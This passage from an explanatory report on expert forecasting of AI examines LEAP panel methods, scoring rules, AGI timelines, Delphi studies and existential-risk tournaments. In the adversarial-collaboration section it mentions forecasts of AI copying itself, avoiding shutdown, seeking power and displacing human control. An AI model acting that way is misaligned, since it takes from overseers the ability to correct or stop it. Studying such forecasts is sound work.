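The words "best match" also matter, because panelists have to choose one of three scenarios even if none fits exactly. They could reasonably choose "rapid" in a world with superb AI programmers and novelists but clumsy household robots. Even the true probability that most of them will choose "rapid" would therefore be higher than the probability that everything in that scenario comes true.

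After readers raised both problems in November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, reworded the result. The institute now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The forecasts did not change, but anyone who had quoted the original sentence as a 23% chance of rapid progress had credited the panel with a forecast that nobody on it made.

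### A baseline that doubled

Murphy and colleagues asked the panel what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, and showed them a starting figure of 2.0% for September 2024. The median expert forecast 18%. The starting figure came from an early version of a study by Bick and colleagues. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6% for November 2024, and Murphy's team now uses the midpoint, 4.1%. The panel's screen also described the 2.0% as the average of a range from 1.3% to 5.4%, although the midpoint of that range is about 3.4%.

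The effect of a higher baseline on the forecast depends on how the experts reasoned. If they had thought directly about the level in 2030, they might still have answered 18%. If they had added 16 points to the baseline, they would have answered 20%, and if they had multiplied it by nine, 37%. All the experts saw the same baseline, so nobody can tell which method is closest to the one they used. Against the higher baseline, the 18% forecast implies a little over fourfold growth instead of ninefold.

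Numbers shown with a question can greatly change the answers of people without special training. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Their estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower when people saw example odds for other rare events. AI researchers are probably less easily swayed, because they work with numbers and know the subject. But the 17-year difference between versions of the HLMI question shows that wording affects their answers too.

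### Split samples, resolution rules and consistency checks

The most direct way to measure these effects is a split sample, in which random parts of a panel see different wordings. It can also show that a change in wording makes little difference. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and gave half of the 1,329 respondents an extra example of such research, about bias in AI models. The answers hardly differed (p = 0.56), so the team could combine the two groups. Splitting the sample leaves fewer respondents for each wording, and it doesn't show which wording is better. If the fixed-probabilities answers are closer to the truth, averaging them with the fixed-years answers makes the forecast worse.

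An explicit resolution rule states in advance who will settle a question and how. LEAP asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous problems in mathematics. To decide whether AI had helped substantially, Murphy and colleagues would ask five specialists whether the AI-assisted part was original, important and unlikely to have been possible without the AI, and go with the majority. A rule like this prevents some arguments after the event, but forecasters may still misunderstand the question. Another LEAP question asked what share of teaching time American schoolchildren would spend using AI tools. The team had vetted the question and it had a resolution rule, but panelists still read it in opposite ways, and the team dropped it from the analysis.

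The rule for settling a forecast also has to match the baseline. LEAP's forecasters were given a baseline from a poll in which 6% of American adults said they used AI for companionship every day. The poll left people to decide what "companionship" meant, but the rule also covers emotional support, social interaction and simulated relationships. A poll that listed all of these could find more users even if nobody's habits had changed. Murphy and colleagues did not test any question with and without its rule, so their results do not show how much the rules improve forecasts.

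Consistency checks look for answers that cannot all be true. LEAP's software is designed to reject some impossible forecasts as people enter them, and the team later adjusted or excluded less than 1% of forecasts. Grace and colleagues cleaned their data afterwards and removed 555 answers with falling probabilities, about 3% of the total. LEAP's lower figure may show that it helps to check answers while people can still correct them, but the questions and panels also differed.

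Such checks miss errors that look coherent, such as answers of 20%, 30% and 50% from someone who misunderstood the question. They also miss contradictions between groups, such as one group giving later dates for surgeons than another gives for HLMI. The organisers could catch these contradictions by asking the same person both questions, pointing out any conflict and letting them decide which date to change. They would also learn whether researchers tend to move HLMI later or the individual occupations earlier.

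## Standing panels of chosen experts

The organisers of a standing panel choose a few hundred people for their position in the field, pay them to return every month and score their forecasts as the outcomes become known. Most respondents to the large surveys, by contrast, answer once, spend about 16 minutes and never receive a score. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, is the first continuous panel of AI experts, according to Murphy and colleagues. Many of its questions are about how much people will use AI.

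### Choosing the 339 experts

Murphy and colleagues wanted the experts "whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult". They looked in four fields and used a different test of prominence in each.

For computer science, the team selected the top 200 researchers by citations to AI papers published since 2012. Citations build up with age, so it added the 100 people with the most citations per year among those who had begun publishing within the past 12 years. It also invited lead authors of the best-reviewed papers at NeurIPS and ICLR. The economists were highly cited researchers on technology and growth, together with past and present members of a well-known panel of American economists. For industry, the team looked for named contributors to the leading language models and drew technical staff at random from private AI companies that had raised at least $500 million. For policy, it drew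 up to five researchers at random from each of 62 think tanks or think-tank programmes.

Too few people joined, so the team extended most of the lists. It also let invited people recommend others, asking each for two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. That led to another 172 invitations. In total, 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 in policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in industry and 68 in economics.

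Response rates were low, especially in industry, where 57 of the 1,640 people on the lists completed a survey (3.5%). In policy it was 96 of 881 (11%). The people who joined also differed from those who didn't. Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of the original invitees but only 8% of respondents. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in risks from AI, made up 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents. (The team applied this label broadly, to anyone whose work focuses on AI safety, for example.)

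The team corrected for these differences by raking, a standard method in opinion polling. Raking gives every respondent a weight and adjusts the weights until the sample matches the invitees on one characteristic, such as age. It then adjusts for each of the other characteristics in turn, and repeats the cycle until all of them match closely. After raking, the respondents with ties to effective altruism had 12% of the total weight, so each counted on average about a third as much as a respondent without such ties. The typical forecast didn't change, and the largest change in any expert forecast was about 0.4 standard deviations.

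This is reassuring about the characteristics the team measured. But raking can only give more weight to the laboratory staff who joined. There were fewer than 30 of them in the first survey, and they may not think like the colleagues who declined. The team also gave each of the four fields a quarter of the weight, although policy specialists are 35% of the members. The right share for each field depends on whose opinion the organisers think should count, so no survey result can establish it.

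Two other groups answer the same questions. One is 60 superforecasters, who earned that label with accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly about geopolitics. The other is 1,400 members of the American public, weighted to match the population. Most of the public group had put a lot of effort into the institute's earlier projects, so they are probably more practised at forecasting than the average American.

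### A month on the panel

Each survey has five or six questions, usually on one theme. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the tenth, which was about health, wealth and other possible benefits. With each question, members see background, past figures where they exist, and the rule for settling it. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year.

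On top of this fee there are prizes for accuracy. When the question is about an amount, members usually give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the scoring rule has to reward them for reporting what they really think. If $x$ is the forecast for quantile $q$ and $y$ is the outcome, the penalty is

$$L_q(x,y)=\begin{cases} q\,(y-x) & \text{if } y\ge x,\\ (1-q)\,(x-y) & \text{if } y<x.\end{cases}$$

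Suppose an expert gives 9% as the 25th percentile for the share of work hours that AI will assist. The penalty is $0.75\times 4=3$ points if the outcome is 5%, but only $0.25\times 4=1$ point if it is 13%. Because the scoring rule penalizes an estimate that is too high three times as much as one that is too low by the same amount, the expert does best by giving a value that the outcome is three times as likely to exceed as to fall below. That value is the true 25th percentile. The incentive is probably weaker for a question about 2040, since nobody can score it for years.

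Murphy and colleagues settle questions with outside data where they can. Where no such data exist, they plan to ask the panel to estimate the true value when the question's date arrives. The faults in the wording of LEAP's questions described in the previous section affect even careful forecasters.

Members also explain their answers in writing. On driverless taxis, experts with high forecasts pointed out that Waymo, the leading American operator, was more than doubling in size every year. They expected its growing fleet to produce data that would improve the software. Experts with low forecasts replied that the technology needs separate work in each region, and that success in Phoenix is weak evidence of success in Boston. Evidence can narrow this disagreement, for example by showing whether Waymo needs less time to open each new city.

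The biggest advantage of a standing panel is that the organisers can see individuals change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares how 264 experts and superforecasters answered the same question in the first survey and again in the spring of 2026. They rated how much AI will have affected society by 2040, on a scale where 8 stands for a technology such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Newcomers can't explain this rise, though they might explain part of the 13-year jump in the large surveys. However, the comparison leaves out everyone who quit, and the number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between the first round and the second.

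### Forecasts of use in 2030

This table shows the quartiles of the individual members' median forecasts, so a quarter of the group gave a median at or below the lower figure and a quarter gave one at or above the upper figure.

| Forecast for 2030 | Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI | Experts | 9% | 18% | 30% |
| US ride-hailing trips by autonomous vehicles | Experts | 10% | 20% | 40% |
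| US ride-hailing trips by autonomous vehicles | Superforecasters | 3% | 8% | 25% |
| US ride-hailing trips by autonomous vehicles | Public | 5% | 12% | 29% |

Autonomous vehicles provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. The experts' median forecast is 20%, with a lower quartile of 10% and an upper quartile of 40%, so even the lower quartile implies almost fortyfold growth. The range is wide enough that a city planning only for the median would be unprepared for the outcome at either quartile. At 10% of trips, driverless taxis could be common in a few cities and absent elsewhere, whereas at 40% they would be an ordinary way to travel, and many drivers would have lost work unless the market had grown.

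The median expert also expects AI to use 7% of American electricity in 2030, up from about 1%. That 7% is one and a half times the share all American data centres used when Murphy and colleagues wrote. A quarter of experts expect 5% or less, but even 5% would be about a fivefold increase.

The median expert expects the number of white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, while a quarter of experts expect it to fall by 4% or more. If the recent trend continued, it would grow by 6.8%. The experts were forecasting the total change, not just the part caused by AI, so a low forecast could also reflect fear of a recession.

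### AGI by 2050, on one condition

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked the panel about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running the system may cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. A system that excelled at everything except law would not qualify, nor would one that a company kept for its own use.

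Members gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The median expert's answer was 80%. Members then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it happened before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median of 2050 for experts, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. For superforecasters, the probability was also 80% and the median year was 2047.

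It is easy to drop the condition and report that experts see even odds of AGI by 2050. But if someone gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, the overall chance by 2050 is

$$0.80\times 0.50 = 0.40 .$$

By the same calculation, the chance is 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. Even odds come in about 2057 or 2058 if the probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. (These figures treat the panel's median answers as if they all came from one person, so they are only approximate.)

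The strict definition can explain only part of such a late date, because high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected by 2042, is in some ways harder to achieve. HLMI includes physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people. The two forecasts also differed in who responded, what was asked and how the answers were combined. LEAP's members were forecasting when most of the panel would agree that a system qualifies, and experts may go on arguing about that for years.

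### Doubt and disagreement in equal parts

The experts' own doubt accounts for 49% of the variation in LEAP's forecasts, and disagreement between them accounts for 51%. A single expert's margin of error would reflect only the doubt. Suppose two experts' forecasts for driverless taxis have means of 10% and 30% of trips, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. Doubt and disagreement then contribute a variance of 100 each, so the panel's standard deviation is $\sqrt{200}$, or about 14 points. Whenever doubt and disagreement contribute equally, the panel's standard deviation is about 40% larger than a typical member's. In the real forecasts for driverless taxis, the median expert's 25th and 75th percentiles were 8% and 35%. When Murphy and colleagues pooled every expert's full range of outcomes, the middle half ran from about 7% to 46%. Most of the extra width was at the top, so a reader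 who saw only the typical expert's range would mainly underestimate the chance of very rapid adoption.

Experts also disagree more when they forecast further ahead. For work hours, the standard deviation of the pooled forecast grows from 5.7 points for 2025 to 22 for 2030, while the share of the variance due to the experts' own doubt falls from 65% to 53%. In points, that doubt grows about three and a half times, from 4.6 to 16, and the disagreement between experts grows about four and a half times, from 3.4 to 15. Experts who seem to agree about next year may therefore have very different expectations for later years.

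The 49% and 51% are approximate because, to calculate a variance, the team had to fit a curve to each expert's three answers, including the ranges below the 25th percentile and above the 75th, where the expert gave no answers. Some of the disagreement also comes from wording. When the panel forecast whether AI would "substantially assist" in solving a famous mathematical problem, experts with high forecasts tended to read the phrase more broadly than those with low forecasts. Better wording would reduce that part of the spread even if the experts learned nothing more about AI.

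A panel's results should therefore include at least the quartiles of the members' medians and the range that a typical member gives. The quartiles show how far apart the experts are and the range shows how unsure a typical expert is, and readers cannot work out either from the median alone.

### What economists expect from capable AI

A forecast of AI's economic effects combines judgments about what AI will be able to do and how the economy will respond. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) designed the survey in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* to separate these judgments. They questioned academic economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public.

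Respondents read slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for what AI can do by 2030, much like the ones in LEAP's first survey. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. The instructions stressed that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation or social norms could delay the use of those capabilities. Respondents gave each scenario a probability, then forecast growth, employment and inequality for 2030 and 2050, both overall and under each scenario.

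The average economist gave a 61.4% probability to moderate or rapid progress. Yet the economists' median forecast for annual economic growth was only 2.5%, the same as in each of the other four groups. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. The economists attributed their caution to slow adoption, an ageing population and the modest effect of earlier technologies on growth.

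Even in the rapid scenario, economists expected growth of only 3.5% by 2050. They also expected the share of adults who have or are looking for a job to fall from 62% to 55%, and the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth. Across the expert groups, forecasters attributed about half of the fall in the labour force, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. These would be large changes, though the American economy has been at similar levels before.

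Karger and colleagues conclude that the experts disagree about the long-run economy mostly because they expect different effects from highly capable AI, and much less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. The survey recorded both the probability each expert gave to each scenario and their forecast for it, so the team could calculate how much each contributed to the spread. In a simplified example, two economists both expect 2% growth unless progress is rapid. If both give rapid progress a 20% chance, but one expects it to bring 3% growth and the other 8%, their overall forecasts are 2.2% and 3.2%. If instead they agree that it would bring 4% growth but put its chance at 10% and 30%, their forecasts are 2.2% and 2.6%.

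Economists' overall growth forecasts are fairly close, but the range widens a great deal when they have to assume rapid AI progress. The apparent consensus on 2.5% growth is therefore a poor guide to what they would say if AI did advance that quickly. The wider range also contradicts the common view that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about the technology, and it means that evidence of fast technical progress would not bring economists' forecasts together.

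The survey's design may exaggerate how much economists disagree about AI's economic effects, because the scenarios fix what AI can do in 2030 but the long-run forecasts are for 2050. Two economists who accept the same scenario may still expect very different technical progress over the following 20 years, and the calculation counts that as disagreement about economic effects. A survey that also fixed AI's capabilities in 2050 could show how much of the disagreement is about economics.

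### Does the choice of panel decide the majority?

Experts in LEAP's four fields gave similar forecasts. Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of fields on 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower figure clearly meant more progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a significant difference. About 20 would be expected by chance, and the extra 12 are weak evidence of real differences because the tests reuse the same people and overlapping questions. The results do not support the popular idea that economists are the sceptics and company staff the enthusiasts.

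But groups of this size can hide moderate differences. A common measure of the gap between two groups is the chance that a random member of one gives a higher forecast than a random member of the other, minus the chance of a lower one. Between experts and the public, the gap for driverless taxis was 0.26. If two groups have $n$ and $m$ members, the standard error of this measure is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{n+m+1}{3nm}},$$

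or 0.094 for two groups of 76. A gap of 0.26 would then reach significance in about four tests out of five. The average gap between experts and superforecasters was smaller, at 0.098, and a test on two groups of 76 would detect a gap of that size less than one time in five. So the fields probably don't differ as much as experts and the public do on driverless taxis, but they could easily differ by as much as experts and superforecasters usually do.

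Even a modest average gap between experts and superforecasters can reverse the majority on a particular question. Suppose the question is whether autonomous vehicles will provide at least 10% of ride-hailing trips in 2030. At least three-quarters of the experts have a median forecast of 10% or more, while at least half of the superforecasters have one of 8% or below. An official would hear a strong majority for yes from the experts and a majority for no from the superforecasters.

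Superforecasters sometimes expect faster progress than the experts do. They expect AI-discovered drugs to account for 45% of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while the experts expect 25%. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. No simple correction would convert one group's forecasts into another's.

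Interviews suggest a deeper split among AI researchers. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on 25 interviews from August and September 2025 about whether AI could take over AI research. Most interviewees at leading AI companies saw a fairly clear path from today's systems to that point. The academics were more divided, and several thought major obstacles remained.

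The interviewees gave several reasons for the difference. Company researchers had watched from the inside as their systems improved and had seen earlier objections fail. Some academics said that their profession rewards criticism, and one feared being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot" for raising the subject. Firm believers also tend to leave universities for the companies, which would produce a divide even if nobody changed their mind. Sceptics added that companies that depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate.

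This is much weaker evidence than LEAP's about how common each view is. Of the 182 people the team invited, 25 agreed to talk, ten of whom came through personal networks or recommendations. Only seven were working at a leading AI company and nine at a university. If six of the seven and four of the nine had called the path clear, a gap at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance about 12% of the time. One author devised the categories alone, and a language model sorted the interviews for the main comparisons. Field and colleagues acknowledge these limits and make no claim about a consensus.

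The result also depends on how they counted answers. In their summary, 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies to increasingly keep advanced research systems for internal use, but in the detailed results, half of the 20 who clearly addressed the question did. Either figure is relevant to LEAP's AGI date, because a system that stays inside a company doesn't meet the panel's definition.

The two studies can both be right, because they compared different people on different questions. Field and colleagues counted only five companies as leading AI companies, while LEAP's industry group also includes staff of businesses that use AI without building the largest models. Only 20 of that group's 76 members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Five of the nine academics in the interviews were doctoral students, while more than half of LEAP's computer scientists were professors.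 LEAP's members forecast measurable outcomes after seeing the same past figures, which probably made their answers more similar. The interviewees talked freely about a process that has not yet happened, a subject on which temperament and workplace culture can influence answers more. To find out whether company and academic researchers differ, someone would have to put LEAP's questions to several hundred people from each group.

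The choice of panel mattered more when Karger and colleagues asked what governments should do. The median forecast of economic growth was the same in every group, but only 13.7% of economists supported a government job guarantee and 37.4% supported a universal basic income, while the public favoured both.

### Choosing experts for their prominence

The best argument for a panel of prominent people is that governments already listen to them. A minister who is going to consult a famous professor anyway is better off with numerical forecasts and reasons from 339 such experts than with the opinion of whichever one was available. The panel also corrects the impression company leaders give. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, but LEAP's median expert expects far slower progress. A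 small panel can also include the economists and policy specialists whom surveys of conference authors leave out, and its organisers can afford to pay members for an hour's thought.

Prominent people also took part. The top-cited computer scientists who responded averaged 120,000 citations, compared with 148,000 for all those invited.

But citations measure success in research, and a person can make an important discovery without being good at estimating when taxis will be driverless. Selection by citations also favours researchers who did well with the methods that now dominate AI, and they may be slow to see the limits of those methods or the promise of others. A researcher whose unfashionable idea turns out to be right in 2035 may well have few citations today, so choosing a panel by citations can exclude people with minority views before any forecasts are collected.

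LEAP's lists also have no category, and neither do the large surveys, for people who deal with deployment from outside the AI companies, such as those who run power grids or license taxis. Several members decline to answer questions on which they have inside information, so on some subjects the panel lacks answers from the people who know most.

For questions about deployment, a better panel would keep LEAP's payments, scoring and repeated surveys but choose some members for their practical experience in the relevant industry. It could also invite some well-qualified researchers at random. If their forecasts matched those of famous researchers, the organisers could stop worrying that choosing members for prominence skews the results. If the forecasts differed, scores on resolved questions would be a better guide to whom to believe than citations.

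## Panels whose members answer one another

A survey collects each expert's answer separately, but some panels let members read one another's answers and reasons, argue about them and forecast again. A dissenter who first gave an unusually late date may then move it closer to the majority's. This improves the forecast if the dissenter had overlooked something, but makes it worse if the original date was right.

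### The Delphi method, round by round

The Delphi method is anonymous forecasting in rounds. Suppose the five truck experts use it to forecast when driverless trucks will carry a tenth of American long-haul freight. In the first round, each expert privately gives a date and reasons. The organiser removes the names and sends everybody all five dates (2038, 2039, 2039, 2056 and 2066) with the reasons. In the second round, the experts can keep their dates or change them. The organiser repeats the exchange until the answers stop changing much or the planned rounds are finished.

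If D moves from 2056 to 2045 and E from 2066 to 2050, the dates span 12 years instead of 28, but the median is still 2039.

E may have assumed that no insurer would cover a driverless truck, then learned from B's comments about a policy that does. Or E may have noticed that 2066 was 27 years later than the median and worried about looking foolish. E's second-round answer would be 2050 in both cases.

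E could also find none of the comments persuasive, but think that three informed people are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. Moving towards their estimates is then sensible, but it gives the panel no new information. An official who treats E's 2050 as independent support for an early date counts the majority's view twice.

Anonymity protects E from the disapproval of a famous professor, but E can still see how many people disagree. Organisers can learn more by asking everyone who changes a date which comment led them to do so, and by looking at who moves. If members are responding to arguments, A, B and C should sometimes move towards E.

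### 272 experts on harms by 2030

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team at MIT's FutureTech group, used the Delphi method to ask 272 experts from 37 countries about harms from AI by 2030. It gives no arrival dates for AGI or any other system, so it is useful here mainly as an example of how a Delphi panel works.

For each risk within their expertise, members divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Members also rated, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable different groups and industries were and how much responsibility each group had for dealing with the risk.

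The first round took place in September 2025. In October, members saw histograms of the first-round ratings and their colleagues' anonymous comments, and could revise their answers. The team repeated this in November with the second-round results.

Members also saw summaries of the comments, at least some of them written by a language model. The summary on AI that pursues its own goals began with experts who predicted substantial to severe harm, and the view that AI has no goals of its own came near the end. Members could open all 12 comments underneath, but such a summary can make a minority look stronger or weaker than it is to anyone who reads only the summary.

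Some members did argue with each other. One complained that colleagues were ignoring how often users deliberately prompt AI to produce toxic content. Another used colleagues' comments to show that a question was unclear. Doctors estimate kidney function with a formula that works less well for some groups of patients, who may then miss out on a transplant. This expert asked whether to compare the resulting deaths with a perfect test or with the expensive blood test that many of these patients wouldn't get. Two people who agree on all the facts could choose different comparisons and give very different figures for the harm, and a single-round survey would record that as a disagreement about AI.

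Saeri and colleagues' main results give one set of ratings, with no comparison between rounds, so a reader can't tell how far answers moved or whether the experts already agreed in September. The team has put its data online, so somebody else may be able to work this out.

Two features of the study would make the movement hard to interpret. In later rounds the team filled in members' previous answers for them, so an unchanged answer may reflect conviction or a wish to finish. Also, 58 of the 272 members did not complete all three rounds, and dropouts can change the size of a majority even if no one changes their mind. For example, if 70 of 100 panelists hold one view and 30 hold another, and 10 of the first group and 11 of the second drop out, the majority grows from 70% to about 76%.

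To report the remaining disagreement about vulnerability and responsibility, the team defined consensus as at least 90% of answers falling within one point of the median and more than 60% falling exactly on it. The paper's supplement gives the second threshold as more than 50%. If 5% of experts choose 2, 20% choose 3, 55% choose 4 and 20% choose 5, they reach consensus under the 50% threshold but not the 60% one.

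The panel reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about the extremes. Part of this pattern comes from the scale. When the median is 5, the highest rating, more than half of the experts must have chosen 5, so the rating automatically meets the 50% condition. A median of 3, however, can occur when only a few experts choose 3.

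For severity, the team applied no consensus rule and published averages of the experts' probabilities. If nobody took further measures against AI risks, the average chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. The width of that interval gives a clue to how much the experts disagreed. If all 120 members who claimed expertise in this risk answered the question, the standard deviation of their probabilities was about

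$$\sqrt{120}\times\frac{26.4-16.9}{2\times 1.96}\approx 27 \text{ points}.$$

A panel in which a fifth of members said 80% and the rest said 7% would have almost the same average as this one, 21.5%, and a similar spread. The average may therefore describe hardly anyone's opinion. Saeri and colleagues say that experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe.

The panel also had no majority on what to worry about most. Each member could pick three of the 24 risks, and the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists. Even this panel may have started with too few sceptics, because some members nominated themselves and people worried about AI were probably more likely to do so.

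### Four months of persuasion

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave its members a reason to engage with one another's comments, which members of a Delphi panel can ignore. It ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and brought together superforecasters and specialists in threats to humanity such as AI, nuclear war and engineered diseases. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) gives the number of forecasters as 169.

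In the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament, members first forecast alone. They then discussed the questions in teams of only superforecasters or only specialists, and later in mixed teams. Finally, each team read another team's arguments. Members could revise their forecasts at each stage. The organisers rewarded good explanations as well as forecasts. Their call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, said that teams would write explanations meant to change other people's views.

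*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters barely changed each other's views in four months of discussion. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%.

This puzzles Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, because participants weighing evidence by the rules of probability should have treated the other side's informed opinion as evidence. They suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely on questions about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. These people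 also overestimated how worried the others were.

The pattern of extreme long-run forecasts only weakly supports this explanation, because someone who sincerely thinks that AI will become dangerous only once it is far more capable would also give a low risk for the next few years and a high one for 2100. The second finding is harder to explain in another way, because people who had listened carefully for four months should have known roughly what the others believed.

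How far these results apply to deployment forecasts depends on how soon the answers become known. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had warned that ordinary forecasting tournaments are a poor fit for existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. A panel that forecasts the share of taxi rides in driverless cars next year will soon find out who was closer, and its members may take each other's arguments more seriously as a result. (The tournament's own short-run questions belong with the record of past AI forecasts.)

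### The search for a question that would change minds

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and only one subject, the risk from AI. It used an adversarial collaboration, a study that researchers with clashing theories design together to test their competing predictions (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*). Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people who strongly disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*).

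Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. The 11 concerned participants were all specialists recommended by the project's funder and people in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks the members read background material, argued in writing and on video calls, and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds about the risk. Most of these questions would resolve by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

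The table shows the two groups' median answers, which come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

| Question | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first forecast | 25% | 0.10% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, final forecast | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
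| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force that decides the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

Both groups expected very capable AI this century, and the sceptics thought it slightly more likely. But their dates for when AI would become the main force in the world were 405 years apart. If the panel had answered only the question about capability, it would have reported a strong consensus, and readers would not have known about the disagreement over dates.

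The concerned group's median fell by five percentage points, only partly because of the sceptics' arguments. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to give AI risk more attention after the release of GPT-4.

The Forecasting Research Institute found moderate evidence against the idea that the two sides had misunderstood each other or hadn't tried hard enough. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, but they started from different premises. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group observed that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

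People with such different starting points can agree completely about new evidence and still remain far apart. In the usual rule for revising a probability $p$, the new odds are

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=L\times\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $L$ is how many times more likely the evidence is if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Suppose both groups see a worrying result and agree that $L$ is 10. A sceptic at 0.10% moves to about 1%, and a concerned participant at 25% moves to 77%. The gap grows from 25 points to 76, though they agree entirely on what the result means. Their odds still differ by the same factor, about 333.

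Stronger evidence could eventually bring both groups close to 0% or 100%, and the search for cruxes aimed to find some that would arrive by 2030. The crux that would narrow the gap most was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. The institute calculated that, for the median pair of participants, the answer would reduce a gap of 22.7 points by roughly 5%, to about 21.5. Questions about AI's near-term economic effects, and many about its general progress, would have narrowed the gap less.

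Some cruxes mattered a good deal to individual participants. As an illustration of a useful one, the institute describes a concerned person who starts at 25% and thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their forecast drops to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it rises to 29.7%. The two possible changes balance, since

$$0.20\times 6.2\% + 0.80\times 29.7\% = 25\% .$$

The upward and downward revisions a forecaster expects to make have to balance, because someone who expects to become less worried should be less worried now. So a consistent forecaster can expect the gap between two sides to shrink only by expecting the other side to move. To expect that, the forecaster must think some informative event is more likely, or less likely, than the other side does. Two groups that make similar predictions for 2030 have few such events to look for, however much they disagree about 2100.

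The groups also found different evidence persuasive. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about research into keeping AI under control, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. The question of whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030 was highly informative for both groups. The institute thinks the more likely reason is that participants would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of important new evidence, but they may also want to agree with their friends.

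The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so an ordinary panel might converge more. With 11 people on each side, one or two more members could also have changed the medians noticeably. But the project does show that time, goodwill and a good understanding of the other side's case are not always enough to produce agreement.

### A private second estimate

Members who have to agree on a group answer are under pressure to give way. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate) avoids this pressure by letting their final estimates differ. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues describe the steps in *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol* (2018).

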